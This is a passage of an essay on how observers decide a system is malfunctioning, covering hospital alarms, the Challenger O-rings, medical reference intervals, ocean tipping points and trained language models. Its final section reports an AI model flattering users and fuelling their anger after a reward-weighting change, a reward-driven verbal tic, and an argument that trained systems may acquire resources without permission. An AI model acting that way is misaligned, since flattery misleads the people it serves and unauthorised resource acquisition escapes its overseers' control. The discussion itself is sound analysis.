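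Researchers know less about how the number of alarms affects people. In laboratory experiments in 1995, James Bliss and colleagues found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. A nurse who did the same with these rhythm alarms would answer one in nine. But *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* points out that nobody has established how much the number of alarms contributes to fatigue in hospitals, and that there is no agreed way to measure fatigue. In *Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses*, a survey of 70 German nurses, those who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. With so few nurses, the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference.

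Many of the San Francisco alarms were avoidable. One patient with a permanently irregular heartbeat had a heart rate of 130 to 135, and the alarm limit was 130. The monitor gave an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days. A nurse could have reduced that number by raising the limit to 150. The patient with 5,725 alarms had a weak signal in six of the seven channels, so the monitor failed to count heartbeats that were clear in the seventh.

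A short delay before an alarm sounds can also reduce unnecessary alarms. The 16-bed cardiac unit had 6,196 alarms for a change in the electrocardiogram that can mean the heart is short of oxygen. Only 9% of these changes lasted at least a minute, as the medical criterion requires, so waiting a minute before sounding the alarm would have silenced the other 91%. Delaying the alarm for a stopped heart by a minute could kill the patient.

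Hospitals that have tried such changes report far fewer alarms. At Boston Medical Center, Whalen and colleagues (2014) removed alarms that stopped without anyone acting, and let nurses adjust alarm limits for each patient. Audible alarms on one ward fell by 89%, from nearly 88,000 a week to about 10,000. An earlier project at Johns Hopkins reported a fall of 43%. Both projects compared a single ward before and after the change, and both suggest that hospitals can remove many alarms. Deaths from missed alarms are too rare for a few weeks of data from one ward to show whether patients became safer.

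### Normalisation of deviance

Raising a heart rate limit makes sense if the old limit was wrong for the patient, but it is dangerous if the only reason is that nothing bad has happened so far. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan describes how NASA gradually began making the second kind of adjustment, which she calls the normalisation of deviance.

The space shuttle's booster rockets came in segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. By design, hot gas should never have damaged the rings, but on the second shuttle flight, in 1981, it burned about 1.3 millimetres off one of them. Engineers found in tests that a ring would still seal with nearly twice that damage, so they accepted erosion below that limit. On later flights gas got past the first ring in some joints, and they accepted that too, because the second ring had held. In 1985 a first ring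 failed to seal and the gas began to erode the second, but the flights continued. On 28 January 1986 both rings in one joint failed, and Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing its crew of seven.

Vaughan argues that the engineers and managers were mostly following the rules. Each departure went through a formal review, and once a flight had survived it, the departure became part of the standard for judging the next. The tank owner's running average failed in the same way, falling as the heater weakened and never raising an alarm. A run of successful flights is also weak evidence of safety. Challenger's last flight was the shuttle program's 25th, and if every flight had carried a 12% risk of disaster, there would still have been about a 5% chance of completing the first 24 safely.

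However, operators can't realistically refuse to run a system whenever it has a known fault. Richard Cook, a doctor who studied accidents, claims in his essay *How Complex Systems Fail* (1998) that complex systems always contain faults and run partly degraded. He says they keep working because they have spare parts and people work around the problems, and that disaster usually takes several faults at once. Cook offers no measurements, and "always" is hard to test, but Google's fleet fits his description, since the service mostly works despite thousands of defective processors per million.

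If Cook is right, finding a fault after an accident proves little about what caused the accident. Suppose inspectors could find a neglected repair in any chemical plant on any day. They would be just as certain to find one whether or not the plant had exploded. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, so finding a neglected repair after an explosion is no evidence that it contributed.

Warnings are also hard to judge once the outcome is known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people descriptions of little-known historical events and told some of them how the events had ended. Those people judged the reported ending more likely than others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know it. They also changed their minds about which details had been relevant. Investigators who know that a rocket exploded will likewise see a clearer warning in an engineer's earlier memo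 about its seals. To judge how clear the warning was, they would need to count the similar memos that came before safe flights. Vaughan argues that the signs looked weak and mixed at the time, because flights with damaged seals alternated with flights without damage.

Yet some of the warning signs for Challenger were recognised before the launch. The evening before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised against launching with the joints colder than about 12 °C, the lowest temperature on any earlier flight. Others pointed out that rings had also been damaged in warm weather, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers. The commission that investigated the accident found that the discussion had left out the flights without damage. Engineers had examined the boosters from 23 earlier flights. Rings were damaged on all four flights with joints below 18 °C, but on only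 three of the 19 warmer ones. If temperature had made no difference, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance that the seven flights with damage included the four coldest. The 18 °C dividing line was chosen in hindsight, which makes this figure somewhat too impressive, but the engineers had raised the question of temperature before the launch, and all the records they needed to answer it already existed.

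## Bodies, ecosystems and climate: systems nobody designed

NASA's engineers could compare a damaged O-ring with the design of the joint. Doctors have no design for the human body, so they measure people and have to decide whom to measure and which differences matter.

### Reference intervals

Most laboratory reports show a reference interval beside each result. To set one, a laboratory typically tests at least 120 healthy people and uses the range covering the middle 95% of their results, leaving out the lowest and highest 2.5%.

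Each test therefore flags 5% of healthy people by construction. If a healthy person has 20 independent tests, the chance that at least one result falls outside its interval is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Because this procedure doesn't involve illness, a reference interval only identifies unusual results. A doctor needs other evidence to tell whether an unusual result is harmful or how many sick people the test would miss.

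The procedure is also circular, because the laboratory has to pick out healthy people before it has a standard of health. Questionnaires, examinations and other tests help exclude sick people, but some who have a disease don't know it and are included. Suppose a disease raises a reading by three standard deviations and 5% of the supposedly healthy sample have it. The upper limit then moves from 1.96 to about 3.05 standard deviations above the healthy average, and the test flags only 48% of people with the disease instead of 85%. Something similar may have happened with ferritin, a protein that stores iron. Many laboratories use a much lower limit for women than for men, and some haematologists argue that this is because many women in the samples were short of iron.

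A decision limit avoids the circularity by using outcomes. Researchers follow people with different readings, see who falls ill, and look for the level at which treatment does more good than harm. That level can be well inside the usual range. In 2017 American cardiologists lowered the threshold for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80. The new definition alone raised the share of American adults classed as having the condition from about 32% to 46%. Like any alarm threshold, a decision limit depends on how much harm or expense each kind of mistake causes, so a cheaper or safer treatment can justify moving it.

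Doctors can also compare a new test result with the patient's earlier ones. Creatinine is a waste product that the kidneys remove from the blood, and its normal range for men is typically about 60 to 110 micromoles per litre. A man whose level rises from 65 to 100 has probably lost about a third of his kidneys' filtering capacity, even though both results are within the normal range. International guidelines therefore define acute kidney injury partly as a rise to at least 1.5 times the patient's baseline within a week.

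The doctor still has to allow for chance. If a person's results vary by 5% around their own average and the laboratory's method adds a further 2%, then 95% of chance differences between two results are smaller than

1.96 × √2 × √(5² + 2²) ≈ 15%.

A personal baseline doesn't help a patient whose kidneys were already failing at the first test. If the doctor keeps updating the baseline, it will follow a slow decline, as the tank owner's running average did.

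### Boorse's account of disease

In *Health as a Theoretical Concept* (1977), the philosopher Christopher Boorse proposed a general definition of disease that was meant to contain no value judgements.

1. The reference class is a group of organisms with the same functional design, namely members of a species of the same sex and age group.
2. The normal function of a part is its statistically typical contribution, within that class, to survival and reproduction.
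3. A disease is an internal state that reduces a functional ability below its typical efficiency.

Unlike a reference interval, this definition counts only shortfalls in function, so exceptionally sharp eyesight is not a disease. It also avoids the circularity, because Boorse takes his statistics from the whole class without first selecting its healthy members.

However, using the whole class causes trouble when nearly everyone has the same condition. Most adults have had some tooth decay, and many older people have hardened arteries. If whatever is typical is healthy, these conditions seem to count as healthy. Boorse replies by also counting as diseases any limitations on function caused by environmental agents, such as the bacteria that rot teeth. He adds that the statistics should cover a longer period than the present, so that blindness would still be a disease if everyone went blind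 tomorrow. The first reply requires some way of telling a harmful agent from an ordinary part of the environment. For example, thin mountain air lowers every visitor's blood oxygen, and it isn't obvious whether that makes them all diseased.

Boorse also leaves it to convention how far below typical a function must fall to count as diseased. If the cutoff were the lowest 2.5%, 2.5% of every class would be diseased, however well or badly the class as a whole was doing.

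The choice of class is also disputed. In 2007 the philosopher Elselijn Kingma asked why classes should follow age and sex but not, say, drinking habits. A heavy drinker with a scarred liver may be typical of heavy drinkers. She argued that no biological fact singles out Boorse's classes as the right ones for defining health, so choosing them relies on a value judgement that the definition was supposed to avoid. Boorse has answered that he is analysing the concept used in medicine, and that doctors compare people by age and sex. This shows that doctors can apply the concept without making a fresh value judgement each time, but not that they would be wrong to use other classes. An 80-year-old with brittle bones is healthy compared with other 80-year-olds and diseased compared with 30-year-olds, and a patient who wants treatment may care more about the second comparison.

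Kingma later objected that a stomach that stops digesting after its owner swallows poison is doing what stomachs typically do after poisoning. Dong and Piccinini, in *Rethinking Biological Functions*, cite her objection and propose that a part malfunctions when it fails to contribute to the organism's goals, such as survival, at an appropriate rate in an appropriate situation. This definition correctly counts the poisoned stomach as malfunctioning if digestion was still appropriate, but somebody has to decide which situations call for digestion.

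### Harmful dysfunction

In 1992 Jerome Wakefield, who writes mainly about mental illness, proposed an alternative, defining a disorder as a harmful dysfunction. A dysfunction occurs when an internal mechanism fails to do what natural selection favoured it for, and the standards of the person's culture determine whether it is harmful.

Each half of the definition excludes cases that the other would admit. A heart on the right side of the chest is a developmental abnormality, but it is not a disorder if it causes no harm. Grief after a death is painful, but presumably no mechanism has failed. Wakefield also cites "drapetomania", a disease that an American doctor invented in the 1850s to explain why enslaved people ran away. Slaveholders considered running away harmful, but it was not a dysfunction. Tooth decay is a disorder however common it is, because teeth evolved to chew and a rotten tooth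 chews badly.

The drawback of this account, as of any selection account, is that it depends on a history we lack. This matters little for teeth, but the history of sadness or inattention is mostly conjecture, so two psychiatrists may agree on everything about a patient's behaviour and still disagree about whether the patient has a disorder. The statistics that Boorse's account requires can at least be collected.

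Both accounts assume that there are many comparable organisms with a shared ancestry. Neighbouring lakes are somewhat alike, but there is only one Atlantic. Ecologists and climate scientists therefore often compare a system with its own past and look for signs that it is becoming less stable.

### Critical slowing down

Some systems have a tipping point, where a small change in conditions moves them into a very different state. Suppose a fish stock normally settles at 1,000 tonnes but dies out if it falls below 200, because the survivors rarely find mates. Heavier fishing lowers the level where the stock settles and raises the level below which it dies out. When the two levels meet, the stock can no longer sustain itself at any size, and it collapses.

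Before that happens, the stock recovers more and more slowly from small setbacks, because the surplus of births over deaths that restores it shrinks as the two levels approach each other. An observer can look for this effect, called critical slowing down, by using the random disturbances that already occur in the system.

Let x be the distance from the level at which the system settles, and let c be the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. Then

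x(next) = cx + random disturbance.

The heated tank follows the same equation with c = 0.9. The correlation between successive readings is also c, so it rises as recovery slows. If the disturbances have variance s², the variance V of the readings settles where V = c²V + s², which gives

V = s² / (1 − c²).

When c rises from 0.5 to 0.9, V rises from 1.33s² to 5.26s², about a fourfold increase. The disturbances are no larger, but they last longer. After ten steps, 35% of a disturbance remains instead of 0.1%.

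Observers therefore watch for rising correlation and rising variance. Neither is conclusive by itself, because stormier weather raises the variance of a stable system and longer-lasting disturbances raise its correlation.

Stephen Carpenter and colleagues tested the idea on a whole lake in Michigan and reported the results in 2011. Small fish dominated the lake. Over three years, the researchers gradually added largemouth bass, which eat small fish, until bass dominated the food web. They monitored a neighbouring lake for comparison. The warning signs appeared in the altered lake more than a year before the change was complete. In 2012 Lei Dai and colleagues reported an experiment with many separate populations of yeast, which they diluted every day, some more heavily than others. The populations closest to collapse showed larger and longer fluctuations, as the theory predicts.

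### Collapses chosen in hindsight

Much of the other evidence comes from records of past collapses, such as abrupt climate changes. *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) argues that choosing cases because they collapsed makes the warning signs look more reliable than they are.

Boettiger and Hastings ran simulations of a population with a threshold below which it dies out. They kept all conditions constant, so there was no approaching tipping point for a warning sign to detect. The population still collapsed by chance in 266 of the simulations. Just before these collapses, they found rising variance and correlation more often than in the simulations as a whole.

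A population can cross the threshold by chance only if it changes in the same direction many times within a short period. Successive readings are then similar to each other and far from the average, which raises both correlation and variance. Shortly before this chance run, an observer would have had no reason to expect a collapse, because the population was still recovering from disturbances as strongly as ever.

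The title refers to a Californian trial in which the prosecution claimed that the probability of a random match with a witness's description was below 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted, but the state's supreme court overturned the verdict in 1968. Among millions of people, several innocent ones may fit a description. Likewise, chance collapses are rare, but someone who searches a long climate record for collapses will find them.

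Experiments such as Carpenter's and Dai's avoid this bias because the researchers chose the lake and the yeast before they knew what would happen. Boettiger and Hastings also fitted a model of an approaching tipping point to the 266 collapses, and it gave no false warnings, though they caution that such models could still be subject to the bias. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), they write that collapses due purely to chance may never be detectable in advance. In *Early warning signals* (2013), Boettiger, Ross and Hastings found examples in the literature of systems that shift abruptly without slowing down first, and of others that slow down without shifting.

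### The Atlantic overturning circulation

The Atlantic meridional overturning circulation (AMOC) carries warm, salty water north near the surface. In the far north the water cools, sinks and returns south at depth. Salt makes the water denser and helps it sink, so the circulation helps to sustain itself by carrying salt north. Meltwater from Greenland dilutes the salt, and in many climate models enough fresh water makes the circulation collapse.

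Scientists have measured the AMOC continuously only since 2004. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen (2023), in *Warning of a forthcoming collapse of the Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, therefore used sea surface temperatures from 1870 to 2020 as a substitute. They took the temperature of a region south of Greenland, where a weaker AMOC should cause cooling, and subtracted twice the global average to remove the effect of global warming. They then assumed that the strength of the circulation, X, changes at the rate

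−(A(X − m)² + λ) + random disturbance,

where A and m are constants and λ stands for outside conditions such as the inflow of fresh water. While λ is negative, X can settle at m + √(|λ|/A). When λ reaches zero, this level disappears and the circulation collapses.

In this model, the rate of recovery is proportional to √|λ|, and the variance is inversely proportional to that rate. If λ approaches zero at a steady pace, 1/variance² falls along a straight line, and extending the line to zero gives the tipping date. In the best fit, λ starts moving toward zero in 1924 and reaches it in 2057. By 2020, 28% of the distance was left, which implies a variance about 1.9 times the original. A second method, which fits the whole model at once, gave a tipping date of 2065, with a 95% interval from 2037 to 2109.

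These dates have changed. The interval was 2034 to 2128 in Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's preprint and 2025 to 2095 in the article as first published. *CorrectionNatureCommunications2023* (2024), an archive of their updated code, reports an error that had shifted the estimate by 8 years. The journal then published their *Author Correction* (2025).

An error of 8 years is small compared with the uncertainty that Morr, Ben-Yami and colleagues (2026) describe in *Extrapolation from historical data cannot reliably predict the time of a potential AMOC collapse*. They mainly object that the model has a tipping point regardless of the data. They replaced its squared term with a cubic expression, which allows either a collapse or a smooth decline. This version fitted the temperatures at least as well and predicted no collapse. They then used it to simulate 1,000 records of a circulation that never tips.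 When they applied the original method to these records, the estimated tipping dates clustered around mid-century.

They also tested the method for calculating the 95% interval, which should include the true value at least 95% of the time, whatever that value is. In simulations with a true tipping date of 2174, about 15% of the intervals ended by 2109, at least 65 years too early. One cause was a penalty in the calculation that discouraged small values of A. Removing it made the interval far wider.

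| Version of the analysis | Estimated tipping date | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Subtracting twice the global average | 2065 | 2037–2109 |
| Subtracting the global average once | 2123 | 2075–2288 |
| Without the penalty on A, original code | – | 2042–2834 |
| Without the penalty on A, improved code | – | 2042–5108 |
| Bayesian version with a weaker assumption about A | 2122 | 2055–2512 |
| Cubic model | No collapse | – |

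The first two rows are Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen's results, and the others are from Morr and colleagues. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen prefer to subtract twice the global average because it best matches a few direct measurements of the circulation. Morr and colleagues could not reproduce this match. They also found that the Pacific at similar latitudes had warmed only 1.02 times as fast as the global average. When they corrected the original analysis's weighting of different areas of sea and left out areas under ice, the record no longer passed the original test for unusually high variance and correlation.

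The temperature data are also a problem. Measurements were sparse in the 19th century, and the dataset fills gaps with values close to the average, which lowers the early variance. The variance therefore rises later partly because measurements became more common. With two other temperature datasets, the same method gave dates spread over thousands of years.

The criticism leaves little reason to trust any particular date, but it is not evidence that the AMOC is safe. Morr and colleagues say that a collapse remains possible and that the circulation may already have become less stable. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen had said that their result depended on the model being approximately right, and that a collapse might be only partial.

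A longer record would help. Boulton, Allison and Lenton (2014), in *Early warning signals of Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation collapse*, found warning signs up to 250 years before a collapse in a detailed climate model, but only after about 550 years of monitoring. Researchers can also look for physical signs of an approaching collapse. van Westen, Kliphuis and Dijkstra (2024), in *Physics-based early warning signal shows that AMOC is on tipping course*, found that the usual statistics were sensitive to the period analysed. They propose tracking how much fresh water the AMOC carries across the southern boundary of the Atlantic, and conclude that the circulation is heading for a tipping point. In a simulation described in *Abrupt Gulf Stream path changes are a precursor to a collapse* (van Westen and Dijkstra, 2026), part of the Gulf Stream jumped 219 km north within two years,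 a few decades before the AMOC collapsed. Satellites have recorded a gradual northward drift there since 1993, but no one has reported such a jump. These physical signs depend less on old temperature records, but they rely on the real ocean failing in the same way as the simulated one.

*Reconciled warning signals in observations and models imply approaching AMOC tipping point* (2025) reports critical slowing down in both observations and climate models. The models matched the observations only when warming exceeded the Paris Agreement's goal, which suggests that the models overestimate the AMOC's stability. However, an artificial rise in the observed variance would also make the real ocean look less stable than the models.

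Researchers disagree on whether the AMOC has weakened so far. *Disentangled Fingerprints suggest no historical weakening of Atlantic Overturning and Subpolar Gyre* (2026) and *A Regime Shift in Atlantic Surface Currents Reveals a Step-like Decline* (2026) reach opposite conclusions. Live Science's *'Nations need to prepare now'* describes an April 2026 study that projects a weakening of 43% to 59% by 2100, about 60% more than earlier models had predicted. Laura Jackson of Britain's Met Office told Live Science that it is still an open question which projections are most likely. But Common Dreams' *'Time for Half Measures Is Over'* quotes Stefan Rahmstorf, an oceanographer at Potsdam University, as saying that the study confirms the pessimistic models.

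### Is a regime change a malfunction?

Even a perfect forecast that the Atlantic circulation will collapse would not settle whether it is malfunctioning. Krohs (2023), in *Function*, points out that biologists judge parts of organisms against a norm, whereas physicists stopped judging nature this way in the Renaissance. An ocean current seems to belong to physics, since it has no designer and no ancestors that selection favoured. A causal-role account could give it the function of warming Europe, but only in the sense that rain clouds have the function of watering crops.

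The best case for calling a collapse of the AMOC a malfunction rests on what Dong and Piccinini call the organismic or systemic account, which defines a part's function as its contribution to keeping the whole system going. But this account gives no reason to prefer the current state to a collapsed one, because either could maintain itself. The AMOC now helps to sustain itself by carrying salt north. After a collapse, less salt would reach the north, and the water there would stay too light to sink.

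Rising variance and correlation can show that a system is about to change, but not whether the change is for the worse. In Carpenter's lake, these warning signs appeared before the lake filled with bass, a change many anglers would welcome.

People can still set a standard for a natural system. Since 2000, European Union law has required member states to aim for "good" status in their lakes and rivers, meaning that their condition differs only slightly from that of similar waters with little human disturbance. This turns an ecologist's comparison into a specification that a lake choked with algae can fail. But just as a laboratory has to decide which people count as healthy, regulators first have to decide which lakes count as undisturbed, and much of Europe has few such lakes left.

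The AMOC has no such specification, but many people have good reason to avoid a collapse, which would bring much colder winters to northern Europe and reduce the land available for growing wheat and maize. An observer who wants to raise an alarm needs to say which of these effects matter, because they may not arrive together. Scharping (2026), in *The Ocean Circulation That Persists Even After a Key AMOC Component Fails*, describes a study suggesting that some overturning between the hemispheres could continue for centuries even as deep water stops forming in the North Atlantic. An observer who checked only whether water still flowed between the hemispheres could then report no collapse after the sinking in the north had stopped.

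## Deciding when a trained model is malfunctioning

Engineers build a language model for a purpose, as they do a camera, but they choose how to train it and do not write its answers, just as nobody writes the path of an ocean current. Nobody has written down the right response to most of what people will ask, so an observer who reads a strange answer may have nothing to check it against.

### How training produces behaviour

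A language model is a neural network that generates text piece by piece. Its answers depend on billions of internal numbers, called parameters, which training adjusts. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines how the company trains the models behind its chatbot, ChatGPT:

1. Engineers start with a base model, which has learned to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing.
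2. They train it to imitate good responses that people or existing models have written. This is supervised fine-tuning.
3. In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses to a prompt, reward signals score them, and the training program adjusts the parameters so that high-scoring responses become more likely.

The reward signals measure such things as whether a response is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. What the model ends up doing depends on how much each signal counts. Suppose a user asks for an opinion of a weak business plan. A frank answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up a share w of the total, then

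frank answer = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering answer = 0.6 + 0.3w.

With w = 0.2, the frank answer scores 0.74 and the flattering one 0.66. With w = 0.4, the flattering answer scores 0.72 and the frank one 0.68. Raising w above a third therefore trains the model to flatter, even though the code contains no instruction to flatter, whereas the program that added instead of multiplying had a wrong symbol in its code.

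*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Medicine?* (Ratti and Zuchowski, 2026) points out that image classifiers learn statistical associations, and that no explicitly coded theory limits which ones they use. A model that seems to recognise a disease may be relying on something irrelevant, such as a hospital's mark on an X-ray. People usually discover these shortcuts only when the model starts to misclassify images.

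### Four standards

In practice, observers judge a language model by whether it follows a published description of how it should behave, how it scores on benchmarks, how it compares with its previous version, or whether users approve of it.

A behaviour document is the closest thing a trained model has to a specification. OpenAI's Model Spec, for example, discourages sycophancy, which means flattering users or agreeing with them too readily. But somebody still has to decide whether a particular compliment is sycophantic. Benchmarks are more precise because they consist of fixed tasks with a scoring rule, but they cover only what their makers thought to test.

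Comparing a model with its previous version reveals changes, much as comparing a patient's blood test with an earlier one does, but it doesn't show whether the changes are improvements, and it misses any fault that both versions share. User approval is easy to measure, since ChatGPT users can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, but people may like an answer that is bad for them.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

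On 24 April 2025 OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished the release on Friday, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. That night the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

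The update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The business plan example shows how this can happen. The frank answer starts 0.2 ahead. If each of three changes reduces that lead by 0.08, the frank answer is still 0.12 ahead after one change and 0.04 ahead after two, but it is 0.04 behind after all three. Testing the changes one at a time would not reveal this reversal.

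OpenAI also tested the finished update before releasing it. The standards disagreed:

| Standard | Result for the update |
|---|---|
| Benchmarks and other offline tests | Generally good, but none of the tests required for release tracked sycophancy |
| Users in a small trial | Seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Some felt that the model was slightly off |
| Model Spec | Broken, as OpenAI recognised after the release |
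| Previous version | More balanced, as OpenAI recognised after the release |

OpenAI went ahead because of the positive test results and later called this the wrong decision. The right standard already existed in writing, but there was no measurement, which is the second of the five steps of detection. Researchers at OpenAI were already working on related problems such as emotional reliance, but the company had not included their work in the release process.

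The weight that the testers' unease deserved is harder to judge, because OpenAI does not report how often its testers had felt uneasy about updates that turned out well. Suppose one update in ten is bad, and testers feel uneasy about 80% of bad updates and 40% of good ones. Their unease then raises the probability that an update is bad from 10% to only 18%. If they feel uneasy about just 5% of good updates, it raises the probability to 64%. OpenAI has since promised to block releases on such signals even when the trial results look good, which will presumably also delay some harmless updates.

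In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a statistics blog, Jessica doubts that expert judgements of a model's personality are stable enough to serve as a standard. She expects them to shift as people learn what models can do, and asks whether the criteria will keep changing as the uses change. OpenAI's account gives her some support. The company had seen much less use of ChatGPT for deeply personal advice a year earlier, and an overly agreeable answer does more damage to someone in distress than to someone making a minor choice.

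Ratti and Zuchowski look to medicine for a more dependable standard. Doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing how they work, because trials have shown that they do, and the two philosophers propose building similar procedures for opaque models. But OpenAI's trial already resembled a drug trial, since it compared how users responded to different versions. Its weakness was that it measured whether users liked a version, and a drug trial that measured only whether patients liked the medicine would favour sugar pills over bitter antibiotics.

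### How OpenAI traced the goblins

Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. Unlike flattery, this habit did not clearly conflict with a written rule. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company traced the cause.

After complaints that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, OpenAI searched its responses for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to include those words in the search. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the model's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

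No single response could have shown that "goblin" had become more common. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression only weakly tied to what the text needs to communicate, and notes that identifying one takes repeated observations in comparable contexts. If "goblin" had appeared in one response in 10,000 before its use rose by 175%, it would still have appeared in only about one in 3,600 afterwards. At the time, OpenAI did not find the numbers especially alarming.

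With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI looked at which users were getting them. ChatGPT then offered a choice of personalities, one of which, "Nerdy", instructed the model to be playful. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. Its rate of mentions, compared with the rate in all other responses, was therefore

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78 times as high.

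OpenAI argues that the goblins would have been spread more evenly if the models had just picked up a fashion from the internet. This was a comparison with peers, like checking one slow server against seven others. It did not prove a fault on its own, since people who chose Nerdy had asked for playful language.

OpenAI next compared outputs from reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that did not. The reward signal meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to score the outputs with these words higher, doing so in 76.2% of the datasets examined. If the words had no effect on the reward, the figure would have been about half. A figure of 76.2% requires at least 21 datasets, with 16 favouring the creature words. If 21 datasets were independent, 16 or more would favour those words by chance about 1.3% of the time. A check of 75 harmless reward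 signals would therefore be expected to produce about one such result by luck, but this signal was the one used to train the Nerdy personality, which was already under suspicion.

Training can turn even a slight preference into a habit by applying it repeatedly. Suppose one response in 1,000 mentions a goblin, and each round of training multiplies the odds of such a response by 1.05. After 100 rounds the odds are about 131 times as high, and roughly one response in nine mentions a goblin.

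This still did not explain why the model mentioned goblins outside Nerdy, where the reward did not apply. OpenAI tracked mentions during training with and without the Nerdy instructions, and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion in both. Reinforcement learning had apparently changed the model's behaviour even without those instructions. Engineers sometimes include a model's outputs in the examples for later fine-tuning, which could then strengthen the tic. OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

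OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But it had begun training GPT-5.5 before finding the cause, and that model mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. For Codex, its programming tool, OpenAI resorted to instructing GPT-5.5 not to mention such creatures unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request, according to Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026).

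The explanation is plausible, although the evidence for it is mostly correlational. A direct test would be to train the same model twice, with and without the Nerdy reward. OpenAI both removed the reward and filtered the data, so if goblins disappeared from a later model's output, that would not show which measure had worked.

### Rewarded but unwanted

On a selection account, mentioning goblins would seem to be one of the model's functions, because past responses that mentioned goblins received higher scores, and this helps explain why the model later mentioned them more often. A model that stopped mentioning goblins would then be malfunctioning.

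A selection theorist could answer that the reward favoured playfulness and that the goblins were a by-product, as the heart's noise is a by-product of pumping. OpenAI's evidence does not settle this, because the outputs with goblins may also have been more playful in other ways. Replacing "goblin" with "problem" in the same output and rescoring it would show whether the word itself increased the reward.

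Another possible answer is that what matters is OpenAI's selection of which models to release. OpenAI didn't release GPT-5.1 because of its goblins, so on this view they are a by-product. This answer works less well for flattery. OpenAI released the GPT-4o update partly because trial users liked it, and they may have liked it partly because it flattered them. Flattery would then have helped the model through both training and release, and could reasonably be called the model's function until OpenAI withdrew the update four days later.

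An account based on intention avoids these results. OpenAI intended to build a helpful assistant with an optional playful style, and did not intend the goblins. They are therefore a side effect, and the remaining question is whether they are a misfunction. Floridi and colleagues set three conditions for saying that a whole type of product misfunctions:

- using it typically produces the side effect;
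- the side effect gives people a reason not to use it;
- a comparable type without the side effect is possible.

The goblins meet the third condition, since earlier models produced fewer of them. Whether they meet the first depends on how often a habit must appear to count as typical. Whether they meet the second depends on the user. The Indian Express' *OpenAI's 'goblin' problem* (2026) quotes one who found it "hilarious" that the model kept calling bugs gremlins, but a lawyer would probably not want a goblin in a contract. The same words can also be correct under one set of operating conditions and a malfunction under another. A goblin is roughly what a user who chose the Nerdy personality asked for, but in Codex it breaks an explicit instruction, which OpenAI wrote only after noticing the habit.

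Supporters of causal roles would look inside the network. *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024), a philosophical paper on explaining neural networks, argues that assessing whether a network fulfils its function requires breaking it down into components and understanding what each contributes. The goblins are a counterexample. OpenAI identified the model's unwanted habit and its probable origin by counting words and comparing rewards, without describing how any component produced the goblins. Knowing the components might reveal how the habit spread beyond Nerdy, but it would not show whether a contract should mention goblins.

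### Design errors and structural features

Floridi and colleagues would probably call the goblins a design error rather than a malfunction. Every copy of the model had the same parameters and performed the calculation they specified. OpenAI's engineers had set up a faulty reward, just as the programmer of x + y had typed the wrong symbol. The investigation partly supports this view, since it led back to a particular reward.

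However, the programmer chose the plus sign, whereas OpenAI "unknowingly" gave high rewards to creature metaphors. Training leaves engineers with even less control over a model than de Haas and Houkes think they have over ordinary software. With GPT-4o, the design error is hard even to locate, because no single change was harmful in the tests and users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings also helped to shape the result. An observer can still call the flattery a malfunction without attributing it to one engineer's mistake, because it broke the standard that OpenAI had published.

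A more radical objection is that some unwanted behaviour is normal for a system of this kind. Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, argues this about instrumental goals, which are intermediate aims, such as acquiring resources, that serve many different ends. He borrows Aristotle's idea of hypothetical necessity, using the example that building a house requires bricks and beams, although bricks have no tendency of their own to become houses. If training rewards long-term planning and the system operates where resources are scarce, acquiring them may become necessary even though no designer asked for it. "This is not a malfunction", Fourie writes, but the ordinary result of giving the system that end in that environment. He concludes that developers cannot remove such goals like software bugs and should manage them instead, for instance by shortening the period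 over which a system plans.

This argument depends on the behaviour being unavoidable, as does the argument that polluting petrol cars do not malfunction. Fourie supports that premise with a conceptual argument rather than measurements. Even unavoidable behaviour can still be unacceptable. If the standard forbids acquiring resources without permission, a system that does so has broken the standard, however predictable this was. Perhaps nobody can then build a system that meets both the goal and the standard, and the developers must give up one of them.

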